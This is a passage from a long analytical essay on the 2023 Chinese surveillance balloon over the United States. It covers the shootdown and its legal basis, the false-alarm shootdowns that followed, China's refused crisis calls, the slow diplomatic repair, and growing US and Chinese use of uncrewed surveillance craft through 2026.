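But an uncrewed balloon was also easier to leave alone at first. VanHerck could watch it drift over Alaska for days because it was slow, unarmed as far as he knew, and unlikely to do anything sudden. NORAD would have been very unlikely to treat a crewed Chinese military aircraft the same way. So the lack of a crew probably contributed both to the decision to shoot the balloon down and to the delay in making it.

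When a senator suggested meeting every deliberate violation with immediate force, Sims warned that other countries might apply the same rule to American aircraft, and that "once you take a shot you can't get it back". Such a precedent would be most worrying for crewed flights, but the United States also sends many uncrewed craft close to other countries' borders.

### What the balloon was built to do

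China's foreign ministry called the craft "a civilian airship used for research, mainly meteorological, purposes". It said that westerly winds had blown the airship far from its planned course, and that China regretted its "unintended entry" into American airspace, which it attributed to force majeure, a legal term for an event outside a state's control. In the Atlantic Council article, Culver says this resembled George W. Bush's expression of regret in 2001. Washington was not ready to respond in kind until it had shot the balloon down.

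On 9 February the State Department set out its case that the balloon was used for spying. PBS reported that U-2 photographs showed equipment for intercepting signals, including antennas that could probably locate the source of a transmission. The solar panels could power several such sensors. American officials also said the manufacturer had direct commercial ties to the Chinese military, and that the balloon belonged to a military-run fleet that had flown over more than 40 countries.

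Investigators who examined the wreckage found Chinese equipment for taking photographs and video alongside ordinary American components, according to media reports summarised by The Japan Times (2023). Anyone could buy the American parts, so they are little help in determining the balloon's purpose. Meteorologists have no obvious need to locate other people's transmitters, though a research balloon might also carry cameras and radio equipment. China has never published the research programme or any weather data from the flight.

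The public evidence for surveillance is strong, although most of it comes from the American government, which has not released its full analysis. The balloon could also have gathered weather data, just as the glider seized in 2016 took ocean measurements for both science and the Navy, but that would not make the balloon a civilian craft.

### Whether China meant it to cross the United States

American officials were at first confident that the balloon's route was deliberate. On the day of the shootdown, a senior defence official told Garamone that China's story of a weather balloon blown off course was false and that the craft had "purposely traversed the United States and Canada". Two days later VanHerck said he thought its path was "purposely built", with operators using its limited steering to catch winds that would carry it over places of interest.

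On 14 February, the Washington Post reported that intelligence analysts were considering whether China had never intended the balloon to enter the continental United States. Another official told NPR that its intended targets were probably Guam and Hawaii (Michigan Public, 2023). This differed greatly from what the White House and the military had been telling the public (Hutzler, 2023). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, did not answer when a reporter asked about Guam and Hawaii (News24, 2023). Confirming those targets would have supported China's claim that wind had blown the balloon off course, but undermined its claim that the balloon was for weather research.

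Milley later said in CBS News' *The bizarre secret behind China's spy balloon* that the balloon had been heading for Hawaii and that its motor could not push against the winds at that height. The modelled turn south of Japan supports his account, because it has a known meteorological cause and took the balloon thousands of miles from the bases that China had watched before. The balloon most likely reached Alaska by accident.

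It remains unclear what the operators did next. Officials told The Washington Post that the balloon's hovering over nuclear sites in Montana was "no accident" and that China might have taken advantage of a mistake. Jedidiah Royal, a Pentagon official, told the senators it would be false to describe the flight as "purely a mistake". But Montana's missile fields cover such a large area that a balloon crossing the state on the wind could pass near them without anyone steering it.

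The balloon could be both a spy craft and off course, as many of the Genetrix balloons were in 1956. China seems to have told the truth about the wind but not about the balloon's purpose. On 4 February the Pentagon rejected the whole Chinese account, including the part about the wind, even though American agencies had watched the balloon turn north and accepting that part could have offered a way to de-escalate.

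Biden said in June that he did not think China's "leadership knew where" the balloon was. American reports that Chinese diplomats were confused and scrambled to produce an explanation give this some support. But diplomats may not know about a military programme that their leaders know about, and the wreckage cannot show what anyone told Xi Jinping.

The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, writes that these balloons are in almost continual satellite contact with an agency in China. If that is right, someone at that agency probably knew the balloon was approaching Alaska, and either did not tell senior leaders or told them and got no order to warn Washington.

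### Whether it collected or sent anything

Accounts of what the balloon collected also changed. In February officials said they had limited its collection and that it could add little to what China already got from satellites. In April three current and former officials told NBC that it had nevertheless gathered intelligence, mostly electronic signals, from several military sites and sent it to Beijing in real time. They said China had steered it over some sites repeatedly, sometimes in figure eights (NBC Chicago). The Pentagon would not confirm this.

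On 29 June the Pentagon's spokesman, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, said that the balloon "did not collect while it was transiting the United States". Army Times (2023) noted that officials had previously denied only that it transmitted data. In September Milley called Ryder's statement a high-confidence assessment, and CBS News reported that experts who examined the wreckage had found that the sensors were never activated over the continental United States. In December NBC reported that the balloon had used an American internet provider to exchange messages with China, including short bursts of data, mainly for navigation (NBC Bay Area).

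The later account is more convincing than the April one because it drew on the recovered equipment. It also explains how the balloon could send data home without sending intelligence. But the two accounts conflict. The April account requires active sensors and more control over the balloon's movements than Milley thought its motor allowed. The Pentagon also had reason to prefer a finding that waiting had done no harm, and it has not published the technical evidence.

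If the sensors were off throughout, American countermeasures prevented collection only if the operators had switched the sensors off because they knew the balloon was being watched. Ryder said the countermeasures had contributed but did not explain how. The finding does not establish what the balloon did over the Pacific and Canada.

Milley said in the interview that it was a spy balloon that gathered no intelligence. Radio Free Asia's fact-check *Did a US official deny the Chinese balloon's spying activities?* found social media posts that treated this as an admission that there had been no spy balloon. But a balloon can be built for spying without collecting anything, and Biden had to decide on 1 February without knowing whether this one would.

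### The law on uncrewed intrusion

The balloon had no right to be where it was, whichever account of its purpose is correct. At 60,000 feet, it was in sovereign airspace, far below any upper limit that states seriously propose.

Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, bars pilotless aircraft from flying over another state's territory without that state's special authorisation. The convention mostly covers civil aircraft, but Article 3 also requires military and other state aircraft to get permission. The balloon therefore needed US permission under Article 8 if it was civilian, as China said, or under Article 3 if it was military. The international rules on uncrewed balloons make an exception for light ones used only for weather observation, but this balloon's payload was far too heavy to qualify.

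China pleaded force majeure. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which many courts treat as customary international law, force majeure excuses a breach when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance materially impossible. A state can't invoke it if its own conduct caused the situation or if it accepted the risk. A sudden turn in the jet stream might qualify. But China launched a balloon with a weak motor into strong winter winds, and there is no public evidence that it warned the United States or Canada before the State Department summoned its diplomat. If the operators then chose to keep the balloon over Montana, the plea would not cover that part of the flight.

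Even a successful plea would excuse only the balloon's entry, without giving it a right to stay or obliging the United States to leave it alone. China's better legal argument was against the shootdown. Under Article 3 bis, a later amendment to the convention, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and China said the F-22 had destroyed such an aircraft. But states adopted the amendment after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, and it also protects "the lives of persons on board", so it is much less clear that it was meant to protect a balloon with no one aboard.

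China protested and promised to defend the rights of "the company concerned", according to CBS News. Julian Ku, who had defended the glider's immunity in 2016, thought the wording of the protest showed that the foreign ministry did not see a clear breach of law. Claiming sovereign immunity, as the United States had for its glider, would also have been awkward for China, because it had called the balloon civilian and would have had to admit that the state operated it. The cases also differed because the glider had been in waters where the United States could at least argue it was entitled to work.

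### Earlier balloons

Chinese balloons had crossed parts of the continental United States at least three times during Donald Trump's first term and once early in Biden's, without causing a crisis. VanHerck admitted that NORAD had not detected them, which he called a "domain awareness gap". Intelligence analysts identified them only later, from other sources. The flights were brief, and reports of them apparently never reached the White House, according to OPB's *This wasn’t the first Chinese balloon over the US* (2023). Mark Esper, one of Trump's defence secretaries, did not recall anyone telling him about one.

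The US military noticed one possible case at the time. In February 2022 it detected an object near the Hawaiian island of Kauai and sent aircraft to intercept it, PBS reports. The incident did not become a diplomatic dispute, perhaps because nobody publicly identified the object as Chinese.

The Heritage Foundation says American agencies had known about the balloon programme for years and could follow its flights from launch. If so, the intelligence agencies may not have shared enough of this with NORAD. Royal told the senators that officials had become more aware of the programme only "in recent months", which could explain why they tracked the 2023 balloon from Hainan but missed the others.

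Senators asked why the military had not shot down the earlier balloons. Dalton replied that the 2023 flight lasted much longer, but when Senator Brian Schatz pressed her, she agreed that a short intrusion is also a violation. The length of the flight made no legal difference, but it gave a man in Billings time to photograph the balloon days before the secretary of state was due in Beijing.

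## After the shootdown: public anger, refused calls and slow repair

The dispute continued after the United States shot down the balloon. Blinken did not visit Beijing until June 2023, and Biden and Xi did not agree to restore regular military contacts until that November. Anger in the United States explains part of the delay, but China had already cut most of those contacts in August 2022, six months before the balloon was seen over Montana.

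### The photographs from Billings

On Wednesday 1 February, Larry Mayer, a photographer for the Billings Gazette, heard vague reports that the authorities had closed the airspace around the city. He went looking for the cause and photographed a glowing orb through a long lens. Chase Doak, a former editor at the paper, also photographed it. The Gazette published the pictures and linked them to the closed airspace and the military jets overhead. News organisations around the world then reported the story. A woman in a nearby town told CNN (2023) that she had gone outside after a neighbour phoned to ask if she had heard the jets.

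The jets and the closure were part of the military's response, so the military itself drew the public's attention to the balloon, at least in Billings.

The photographs did force the government to speak. One official admitted to CNN that "people were just going to see the damn thing". When a reporter asked why the Pentagon had announced this balloon and not the earlier ones, its spokesman, Pat Ryder, cited the pictures online as part of the reason. A spokesperson for Blinken later told Fox News that he had "advocated strongly" for telling the public. He could have done so and also warned a Chinese diplomat that publicity would damage relations. The same Trump administration officials who described that warning said another senior American diplomat told Chinese counterparts on 1 February that the longer the problem lasted, the more likely the news was to get out. This was a reasonable way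 to press China to act quickly, but the balloon's operators could do little against the wind.

### Congress and the polls

Republicans attacked Biden for not shooting the balloon down at once. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought Biden should have shot it down before it reached American airspace. In the House debate of 9 February, printed in the Congressional Record's *Condemning the Chinese Communist Party's Use of a High-Altitude Surveillance Balloon* (2023), he said he had never seen a rival fly a spy craft "that you could see from the ground with your own eyes". Ann Wagner of Missouri had watched it from the suburbs of St Louis while friends and relatives called her in alarm. Russell Fry of South Carolina, who had seen the F-22 destroy it off his home town, called the administration's response negligent.

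Democrats defended the decision to wait but criticised China just as strongly. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Beijing needed to admit it had sent a spy balloon. Brad Sherman of California considered the balloon the smallest of China's offences against American sovereignty, and used it to argue for new tariffs and arms sales to Taiwan.

The U.S. House of Representatives condemned China's "brazen violation" of American sovereignty by 419 votes to 0, with 15 members absent, according to LegiScan's *US HR104* (2023). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser called the vote a rare and swift bipartisan rebuke. In the non-binding *H. Res. 104* (2023), the House urged the government to act "promptly and decisively" against foreign surveillance craft and asked for briefings on eight subjects. It distinguished this flight from earlier ones by how long the balloon stayed over the country.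 The resolution doesn't criticise Biden, which helps explain why every Democrat present could support it.

In a YouGov (2023) survey of 1,500 US adults on 11–14 February, 79% thought shooting the balloon down was right and 7% thought it was wrong. A smaller majority, 55%, agreed with Biden's decision to wait until it was over water, while about a third disagreed, including half of Republicans and a tenth of Democrats. In the same survey, 43% called China an enemy, the highest share since YouGov began asking the question during Trump's first term.

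A week later, 58% disapproved of Biden's handling of relations with China and 40% approved, according to AP-NORC's *Approval of Biden’s foreign policy performance remains stable* (2023). But his overall approval, at 45%, and approval of his foreign policy were both slightly higher than in January. Waiting seems to have done him little political harm, despite the criticism in Congress.

### What the anger changed

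John Culver, a former CIA analyst writing for the Atlantic Council, warns that in a real crisis, public opinion and partisan rancour would tend to speed up escalation before either government had established the facts. The balloon incident only partly supports this. Biden approved the shootdown on 1 February, the day before the Pentagon announced the balloon, so the national outcry cannot have caused that decision. It didn't make him act sooner either. Republicans demanded for three days that he shoot the balloon down immediately, but he followed the military's advice to wait until it was over the ocean. At most, the outcry made it much harder for him to change his mind and let the balloon leave.

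Blinken would probably have made his visit if the balloon had stayed secret. If the Trump officials described the records accurately, he still hoped on 1 February that a quick solution would save the trip. Two days later, with the balloon all over the news, the State Department postponed it hours before he was due to leave. According to CNN, Biden thought the balloon would dominate the talks, and a senior State Department official said it would have "significantly narrowed the agenda". Some of this concern would have existed without the publicity, because Blinken would still have had to raise the intrusion in private. But the earlier balloons had not stopped diplomatic visits, and officials had intended to keep this one quiet too.

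Charlie Parton, a retired British diplomat, argued in Radio Free Asia's *Balloon episode shows US-China crisis management weakness* (2023) that Blinken should have gone to Beijing anyway and raised the balloon at every level. This is a good argument on diplomatic grounds, since a visit would have let the two governments talk when they most needed to. But Blinken would have arrived while the balloon was still over the United States, and Congress would have attacked him for it.

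On 10 February, the day after the House vote, the Commerce Department restricted exports of American technology to five Chinese companies and a research institute, which it accused of supporting the Chinese military's balloon programme. It did not say that any of them had made this balloon. American agencies had known about the programme before the flight but had not publicly imposed these sanctions, so the publicity probably prompted them, or at least brought them forward. The administration could not easily have punished firms for a balloon programme while keeping the balloons secret.

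All these measures were diplomatic or economic. Nobody had died, and even the angriest speakers in the House mostly said Biden should have destroyed the balloon earlier or should destroy the next one. The case fits Lin-Greenberg's expectation that governments and their publics show restraint when there are no casualties, but it also shows that an uncrewed craft can cause great anger if people can see it over their homes.

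### Three false alarms

A radar receives echoes from birds, weather and drifting rubbish as well as aircraft. To keep the display readable, operators set a minimum speed, called a velocity gate, and the system hides anything slower. NORAD had set its gates mainly to find bombers and missiles, so they could also hide balloons, which move at the speed of the wind. NORAD lowered the gates after the Chinese balloon's flight. A NORAD general later told Canadian parliamentarians that the change was meant to detect slower objects that reflect less of a radar's signal, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

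US fighters soon shot down three more objects. On 10 February an F-22 shot down an object about the size of a small car off northern Alaska. The next day another F-22 shot down a small cylinder over Canada's Yukon territory, with the approval of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. On 12 February an F-16 shot down an eight-sided object with strings hanging from it over Lake Huron, after a first missile missed.

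That evening, VanHerck described the pursuit of the Lake Huron object in a briefing transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). On 11 February NORAD had picked up a radar contact about 70 miles north of the border and sent F-15s from Oregon, but they found nothing before dark, and the radar operators lost the contact too. NORAD called it an anomaly. Hours later a faint contact, probably but not certainly the same one, appeared farther east, and fighters followed it across Lake Michigan the next day. The pilots were flying so much faster than the object that VanHerck did not trust their descriptions of it. They ruled out guns because they would have had to fly dangerously close before they could see it.

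VanHerck judged that the object was not a military threat, and he had seen no hostile act or intent. He could not say what kept it in the air. NORAD had now shot down four objects in eight days, and he could not recall it ever shooting anything down over North America before that month.

At the briefing, a reporter asked why the military had let a known Chinese spy balloon cross the country but was shooting down unknown objects faster and faster. Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defence, answered that the unknown objects were flying low enough to endanger airliners, while the Chinese balloon had flown far above air traffic. They were also much smaller, so their debris was less dangerous. These are good reasons. But Dalton added that officials "knew" the objects, like the balloon, were potentially surveilling sensitive military sites. That is hard to reconcile with her admission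 that the military had not been able to identify them.

Four days later Biden said that the objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers, and that nothing suggested they were part of China's programme or surveillance craft from any other country (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response*, 2023). There was also no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky, and NORAD was just detecting more of those already there.

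Nobody has publicly established what the three objects were. The United States and Canada ended their searches on 17 February. Searchers recovered debris around Lake Huron that came from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment, but TWZ's *Details About Search For Mystery Object Shot Down Over Lake Huron Disclosed* notes that it may not have come from the shootdown. In May 2026 a Pentagon office released a 46-second infrared video that appears to show the missile hitting the Lake Huron object (Trevithick 2026, *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s*). The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office's *DOW-UAP-PR071* (2026), which accompanies the video, warns against treating the video's description as a finding about what happened.

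Lowering the gates was sensible, because NORAD had missed earlier Chinese balloons. The mistake was to treat the new detections with almost as much suspicion as the balloon that had prompted the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one slow object in a thousand is a foreign spy balloon, and that analysts wrongly suspect only 1% of the harmless ones. They would raise about ten false alarms for each real spy balloon. A more sensitive radar does not change that ratio, but it detects many more objects, so analysts raise more false alarms in total.

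The alarm probably also made officials more willing to shoot. As Biden finished his remarks, reporters shouted that critics considered the shootdowns an overreaction to political pressure, and he left without answering. Dalton said Biden had acted out of "an abundance of caution". The players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames had been similarly quick to suspect an uncrewed intruder. The errors here used up four missiles, worth at least $1.5 million, and destroyed some inexpensive equipment. Shooting down a crewed aircraft by mistake would have been a disaster, and shooting down another government's research balloon would have started a new dispute.

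VanHerck urged reporters not to attribute the objects to any country. This mattered because many people would have believed an accusation against China that week, and officials would then have had to withdraw it. Other governments were nervous too. Chinese authorities said on 12 February that they were preparing to shoot down an unidentified object near a naval base at Qingdao, and two days later Romanian fighter jets searched for another and found nothing.

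Biden ordered "sharper rules" for telling dangerous objects from harmless ones and said they would stay classified so that other countries could not use them to avoid detection. He also promised a better inventory of uncrewed objects over the United States and asked Blinken to work towards international norms. An inventory would deal with the false alarms more directly than better radar, because NORAD could check a strange object against a list of known ones.

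### China's protest

Beijing at first expressed regret for the balloon's "unintended entry" but became much harsher after the shootdown. On 5 February Xie Feng, a vice foreign minister, protested to the American embassy that the United States had used force indiscriminately against a civilian airship that was about to leave its airspace, and reserved China's right to respond further. The next day a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called the shootdown unacceptable and irresponsible and accused Washington of hyping up the incident, an accusation similar to the defence ministry's in 2016. A week later the foreign ministry claimed, without giving evidence, that American balloons had illegally crossed Chinese airspace more than ten times since the start of 2022. John Kirby denied that any American surveillance craft was in China's airspace.

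The charge of overreaction had some basis. The balloon was hours from leaving the country, American officials had judged the intelligence risk to be low, and the military then shot down three objects that were probably harmless. But the balloon was in American airspace without permission, and China had offered no way to remove it. China also asked the United States to accept an innocent explanation that was untrue, judging by the wreckage.

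A second Chinese balloon was over Latin America at the same time. China said it was on a test flight and had also blown off course. The Colombian air force judged it no threat and tracked it until it left. Colombia had less reason for alarm than the United States because it had no comparable rivalry with China and no missile fields for a balloon to cross. Still, its response shows that a government can leave a visible foreign balloon alone without starting a crisis.

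China did not retaliate with force for the loss of its balloon. On 16 February it put sanctions on two American arms makers, Lockheed Martin and a division of Raytheon, but officially for selling weapons to Taiwan. This restraint is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because China had little reason to use force anyway. The F-22 destroyed the balloon in American airspace, China had already expressed regret that it was there, and a military response would have been hard to reconcile with the claim that it belonged to a civilian company. Shooting down an American surveillance balloon over China would have been an obvious reply, but no such balloon appeared.

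### The refused call

Within hours of the shootdown, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to Wei Fenghe, China's defence minister, over a crisis line, but Wei declined. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, the Chinese defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and that the shootdown had set a "pernicious precedent".

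A crisis channel is a pre-arranged line or meeting through which two governments can talk during an incident. By 2023 the United States and China had three such lines: one for their presidents (set up in 1998), one for their defence ministries (2008) and one for incidents in space (2015). Under the 2008 agreement, a government that receives a request for a call has at least 48 hours to reply, though officials may talk immediately.

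Chinese leaders have often not taken such calls. In 2001 George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang Zemin after the collision off Hainan and failed, as Michael Green, who worked on Asia policy in Bush's White House, recalled in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023). When Chinese vessels surrounded the survey ship Impeccable in 2009, the phone in Beijing "just rang", a former Pentagon adviser told Fortune, and the two militaries did not speak until about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 agreement, said Chinese staff would answer test calls and holiday greetings, but for anything sensitive they would promise to call back when their leaders were ready and then not do so.

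Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defence, told senators that China opened and closed military channels to show its pleasure or displeasure with Washington. Green thinks the silence also has a military purpose, because Chinese officers do not want to make American patrols near China safer and more routine. "They want us to be anxious and nervous," he said. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disagrees that the silence is tactical. He thinks Chinese officers fear being blamed for a mistake, and that nobody wants to take bad news to the top.

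Kevin Chen of RSIS, a Singapore graduate school, gives two explanations for the refused calls. Chinese officials have little freedom to talk without approval from above, and a 2020 Chinese military text recommends using an unavoidable crisis for political ends, so taking a call might look like giving in too early. Chen also describes a call that succeeded after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Mark Milley phoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that the American government was stable and would not attack China. They talked for more than an hour.

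That call counts against the idea that the Chinese system can't respond in time, because Li answered when China badly wanted the information. Cha's explanation better fits the days before the shootdown, when, according to Chen, American diplomats at first got no answers to their questions and then got slow ones. By the time Austin asked for a call, the balloon was public knowledge, so there was no bad news to hide from Xi. Wei's refusal looks like a deliberate protest, which is how his ministry explained it.

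Chen seems too optimistic in writing that "a quick call" could have solved the problem. When Austin tried to reach Wei, the balloon was already in the sea and the State Department had postponed Blinken's trip. According to CNN, American officials had also told Chinese counterparts throughout the week that a shootdown was likely. A call might have softened the protests, but there was no further action to prevent. The refusal was more worrying as a sign of what might happen in a crisis still developing, with ships or aircraft close together.

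Washington also avoided talking, and both governments treated a conversation as something the other had to earn. Biden said publicly on 16 February that he expected to speak to Xi, and believed their relationship could help calm the dispute. His national security advisers talked him out of it, according to an NBC News report quoted by Political Wire (2023). Blinken had postponed his trip in protest as well as for practical reasons, since he called the flight an "irresponsible act" that had undermined the purpose of his visit.

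Military communication was already poor before the balloon. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, defence policy talks and the regular meetings on safety at sea. Biden and Xi met in Bali that November and agreed to resume some dialogues, and Austin met Wei in Cambodia a week later. The balloon interrupted this recovery before most of the regular military meetings had resumed.

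### From Munich to California

Blinken met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, on 18 February at a security conference in Munich. Earlier that day Wang had publicly called the American reaction hysterical. Blinken told him that such an intrusion must never happen again, and said afterwards that Wang had not apologised. Relations worsened in early April, when Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor, in California, and China held military exercises around Taiwan. Tension over Taiwan would probably have delayed a recovery that spring even without the balloon.

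On 10 and 11 May Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang in Vienna for more than eight hours, with little advance publicity. American officials said both sides wanted to move past the balloon. At a summit in Japan ten days later, Biden called it "silly" and predicted that relations would soon thaw.

Military contacts recovered more slowly. Li Shangfu, who had replaced Wei as defence minister in March, refused to meet formally with Austin at a conference in Singapore in early June. The United States had put sanctions on Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons and had not lifted them. During the same conference, a Chinese warship crossed about 150 yards in front of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait, endangering both crews. The cancelled talks on safety at sea were meant to prevent such encounters.

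Blinken finally visited Beijing on 18 and 19 June and met Xi, but China would not agree to restore the military channels. The day after the visit ended, Biden told donors in California that Xi had been upset about the balloon because he hadn't known where it was. He called this a great embarrassment for dictators. Saying that Xi hadn't known could have helped both governments, because it meant that he had not ordered the intrusion. But Biden said it in public and called Xi a dictator, and China protested. The damage was small, and two members of Biden's cabinet, Janet Yellen and Gina Raimondo, visited Beijing that summer as planned.

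Washington also withheld its findings on the balloon. Chinese officials had warned that publishing them would force Beijing to react strongly, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by the Washington Free Beacon's *White House Shuts Down Pentagon Request To Display Chinese Spy Balloon*. Blinken said the matter "should be closed". Republican senators demanded the report, and their complaint was fair, because the public still can't check the government's claims about what the balloon collected. But the warning suggests that the Chinese government worried about its own public too, and could be more flexible if the evidence stayed out of the news.

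Xi removed Li from office in October, so the sanctions on him were no longer an obstacle to a defence ministers' meeting. On 15 November Xi and Biden met near San Francisco, a year after their meeting in Bali. They agreed to resume high-level military communication, the defence policy talks and the meetings on safety at sea, and to open a line between regional commanders. The two countries' top officers spoke by video in December. Officials met again in April 2024 to discuss dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft (Baldor, 2024, *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*).

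### Why 2016 took days and 2023 took months

China held the American glider for five days in 2016. In 2023, Blinken arrived in Beijing 135 days after postponing his trip over the balloon, and the two countries agreed to resume military contacts 284 days after the shootdown. The 284-day figure exaggerates the balloon's effect, because most of those contacts had stopped before the flight, whereas in 2016 there were no suspended contacts to restore. The delay to Blinken's visit is a fairer measure, although tension over Taiwan in April 2023 probably lengthened it.

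The balloon was a more serious matter than the glider because it crossed the American homeland and passed near nuclear missiles, while the glider was in waters off a third country. But earlier Chinese balloons had also crossed American territory without causing a crisis between the two governments, because the public didn't know about them. Publicity alone wasn't enough to cause a long crisis either, since CNN reported the glider's seizure within about a day and the dispute was over by the following week. Few American voters could have had strong feelings about a glider off Subic Bay that they had never seen. A foreign craft over the homeland that people could watch for themselves was much harder for a president to treat as routine.

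The length of each incident explains little, since the balloon flew over North America for only about two days longer than China held the glider. The balloon's slow flight mattered mainly because more people kept seeing and photographing it in the same week that Blinken was due to leave.

Poor relations were probably the main reason the aftermath lasted so long. Relations were also tense in December 2016, after Trump's call with Taiwan's president, but the two navies could still talk, and the Pentagon could leave its remaining complaints for the regular talks on safety at sea. China had cancelled those talks in 2022, so after the balloon incident, even routine military contact needed a decision from the two presidents.

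The glider dispute also had an obvious solution. China could return the glider that the United States wanted back, and neither had to accept the other's story. After the F-22 shot down the balloon, there was no similar exchange to make. A Chinese diplomat asked for the wreckage on French television, but American investigators wanted to study it, and the United States refused to return it. Washington wanted China to admit to spying, which China would not do. The dispute ended as the two governments gradually stopped pressing each other about it.

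## 2024 to 2026: more encounters with uncrewed craft, and the rules that cover them

American and Chinese officers resumed their regular talks on safety at sea in April 2024. Since then the United States has sent more drones on surveillance flights near China, and private companies and American allies have begun using uncrewed craft in the same waters. The two militaries wrote their rules for encounters with each other in 2014 and 2015, with crewed ships and aircraft in mind.

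### How far surveillance has moved to drones

The most detailed public figures come from the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), a Beijing-based think tank that tracks ships and aircraft through open data. SCSPI's *An Incomplete Report on US Military Activities in the South China Sea* (2026) puts the number of American reconnaissance flights over the sea at about 1,200 in 2025. Global Times (2025) reported SCSPI's figure for 2024 as about 1,000. SCSPI attributes the increase mainly to drones and to flights from bases in the Philippines.

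The full Chinese text, SCSPI's *2025年美军南海军事活动不完全报告* (2026), attributes about 30% of the flights to drones, which would be some 360 flights, or about one a day. SCSPI thinks large drones may eventually fly as often as large crewed aircraft, but crewed aircraft still make more than two-thirds of the flights. About 450 flights began in the Philippines, where crewed P-8A patrol planes and MQ-9 Reaper drones took off once or twice a day for Scarborough Shoal and the Spratly Islands.

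These figures are rough because SCSPI counts aircraft from the position signals they broadcast, which it estimates catches about 70% of flights. If the 1,200 are only the flights it caught, the true total was nearer 1,700. The drones' share could then be higher or lower than 30%, depending on how often their operators switch the signal off. SCSPI may also have reused the 30% from an earlier report, because *Large U.S. UAVs Increasingly Becoming the Mainstay for Close-in Reconnaissance Against China* (2025) gave the same share in September of that year. SCSPI argues that American surveillance violates international law, so it has a reason to stress the number of flights, but less reason to exaggerate the drones' share.

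American sources confirm the deployments but do not say how many flights there were. *Marines send Reaper drone unit to South China Sea* (Slayton, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the Marine Corps sent a Reaper squadron from Arizona to the Philippines to support reconnaissance over the South China Sea. The US government defended the deployment by calling China's maritime rhetoric "increasingly coercive" (Military.com, *White House Calls China's South China Sea Claims 'Increasingly Coercive'*, 2025).

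Moral hazard may explain part of the increase. China Daily's *US presence in South China Sea noted* (2026) lists lower operational risk among the reasons for using drones, but also lists their range and endurance. The Triton, a large Navy drone, can fly for more than 30 hours, so the Navy would have reason to want it even if nobody worried about losing a crew. SCSPI notes that the Navy chose the Triton as early as 2008 to replace the EP-3. In 2001, China detained the 24 crew members of an EP-3 on Hainan.

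Events also affect the number of flights. In November 2025 the Fujian, China's newest aircraft carrier, sailed into the South China Sea for the first time since entering service. SCSPI then saw about five American flights a day for several days. Flights fell from 102 in January 2026 to 72 in February, though the daily rate fell by only about 22% because February is shorter. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) links the drop partly to the war between the United States and Iran.

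Crewed US ships have been less visible at sea. The US Navy publicly challenged China's claims by sailing close to disputed islands twice in 2025, down from six times in 2023, according to Albee Zhang (2026), in *US shifts South China Sea reconnaissance towards drones, Philippines*. SCSPI counted 197 ship-days in the South China Sea in 2025 by American survey and surveillance ships, including the Bowditch, which lost its glider in 2016. Most of the surveillance ships are more than 30 years old, and in March all five were in port in Japan at once. SCSPI's count doesn't include any gliders the ships may launch, and there is no public figure for American underwater drones in these waters.

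China is expanding its fleet of uncrewed craft. *China's new drone mothership targets US undersea edge* (Honrada, 2026) describes Chinese support ships that can carry, launch and recover uncrewed craft the size of submarines. An American crew may be the next to find a rival's craft in the water. The US Navy would then have to respect the immunity it claims for its own craft or explain why China's should not have it.

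### A private drone films a Chinese destroyer

On 16 June 2026 a small uncrewed boat called a Lightfish filmed a Chinese guided-missile destroyer about 65 miles north-west of Luzon, the main island of the Philippines. The boat, which costs about $240,000, belonged to Seasats, a Californian company. Seasats gave the video to Reuters, which confirmed the ship's type from its deck and mast, and the date and place from the company's data. Reuters published its report on 29 July, and The Straits Times also ran it as *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026).

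China's embassy in Washington said it had no knowledge of the encounter and offered no comment, according to The Straits Times. This reply had no downside for China, because the drone had left and the destroyer had apparently not reacted to it. The Philippine embassy said it would remind "all parties" to avoid escalating tensions, especially any "found trespassing" in the country's EEZ. That could apply to both the drone and the destroyer. Strictly, neither was trespassing, since foreign vessels are free to sail through an EEZ. But if the Lightfish was also collecting data about the sea, the 2016 dispute over Philippine consent would arise again.

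In 2016 the Bowditch's crew could tell the Chinese who owned the glider. A Chinese officer who found a Lightfish on its own would find it harder to tell who owned it and what it was doing. Seasats boats have carried cameras, sonar and equipment for intercepting signals. The company is private but has recently won more than $100 million in US government contracts, and it is unclear whether the Lightfish was working under one of them in June. If it was on private business, it had no sovereign immunity, although China would still have had no general right to seize an American vessel off Luzon.

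It is also becoming harder to tell who owns an uncrewed craft. In June 2026 the United States gave the Philippine military four solar-powered sea drones that can operate for up to 30 days, according to AsiaOne's *US gives Philippines solar-powered sea drones to boost maritime surveillance* (2026). If a Chinese crew picked one up, it would have an American-made craft that belonged to the Philippines, and China might protest to the wrong government.

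Private ownership also changes who decides whether to publicise an encounter. American officials at first tried to keep both the glider's seizure and the balloon's flight quiet, but Seasats had a commercial reason to publicise its encounter. The company says its craft have met Chinese warships several times over the years, and a government that wanted to keep such a meeting quiet might be unable to.

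### Chinese footage of a strike on an uncrewed vessel

On 6 August 2026 the Chinese military released a short video, *When Drones Swoop* (China Military Online, 2026). According to its one-line caption, it shows army drones finding and striking an "unidentified" uncrewed surface vessel. The caption gives no place, date or owner.

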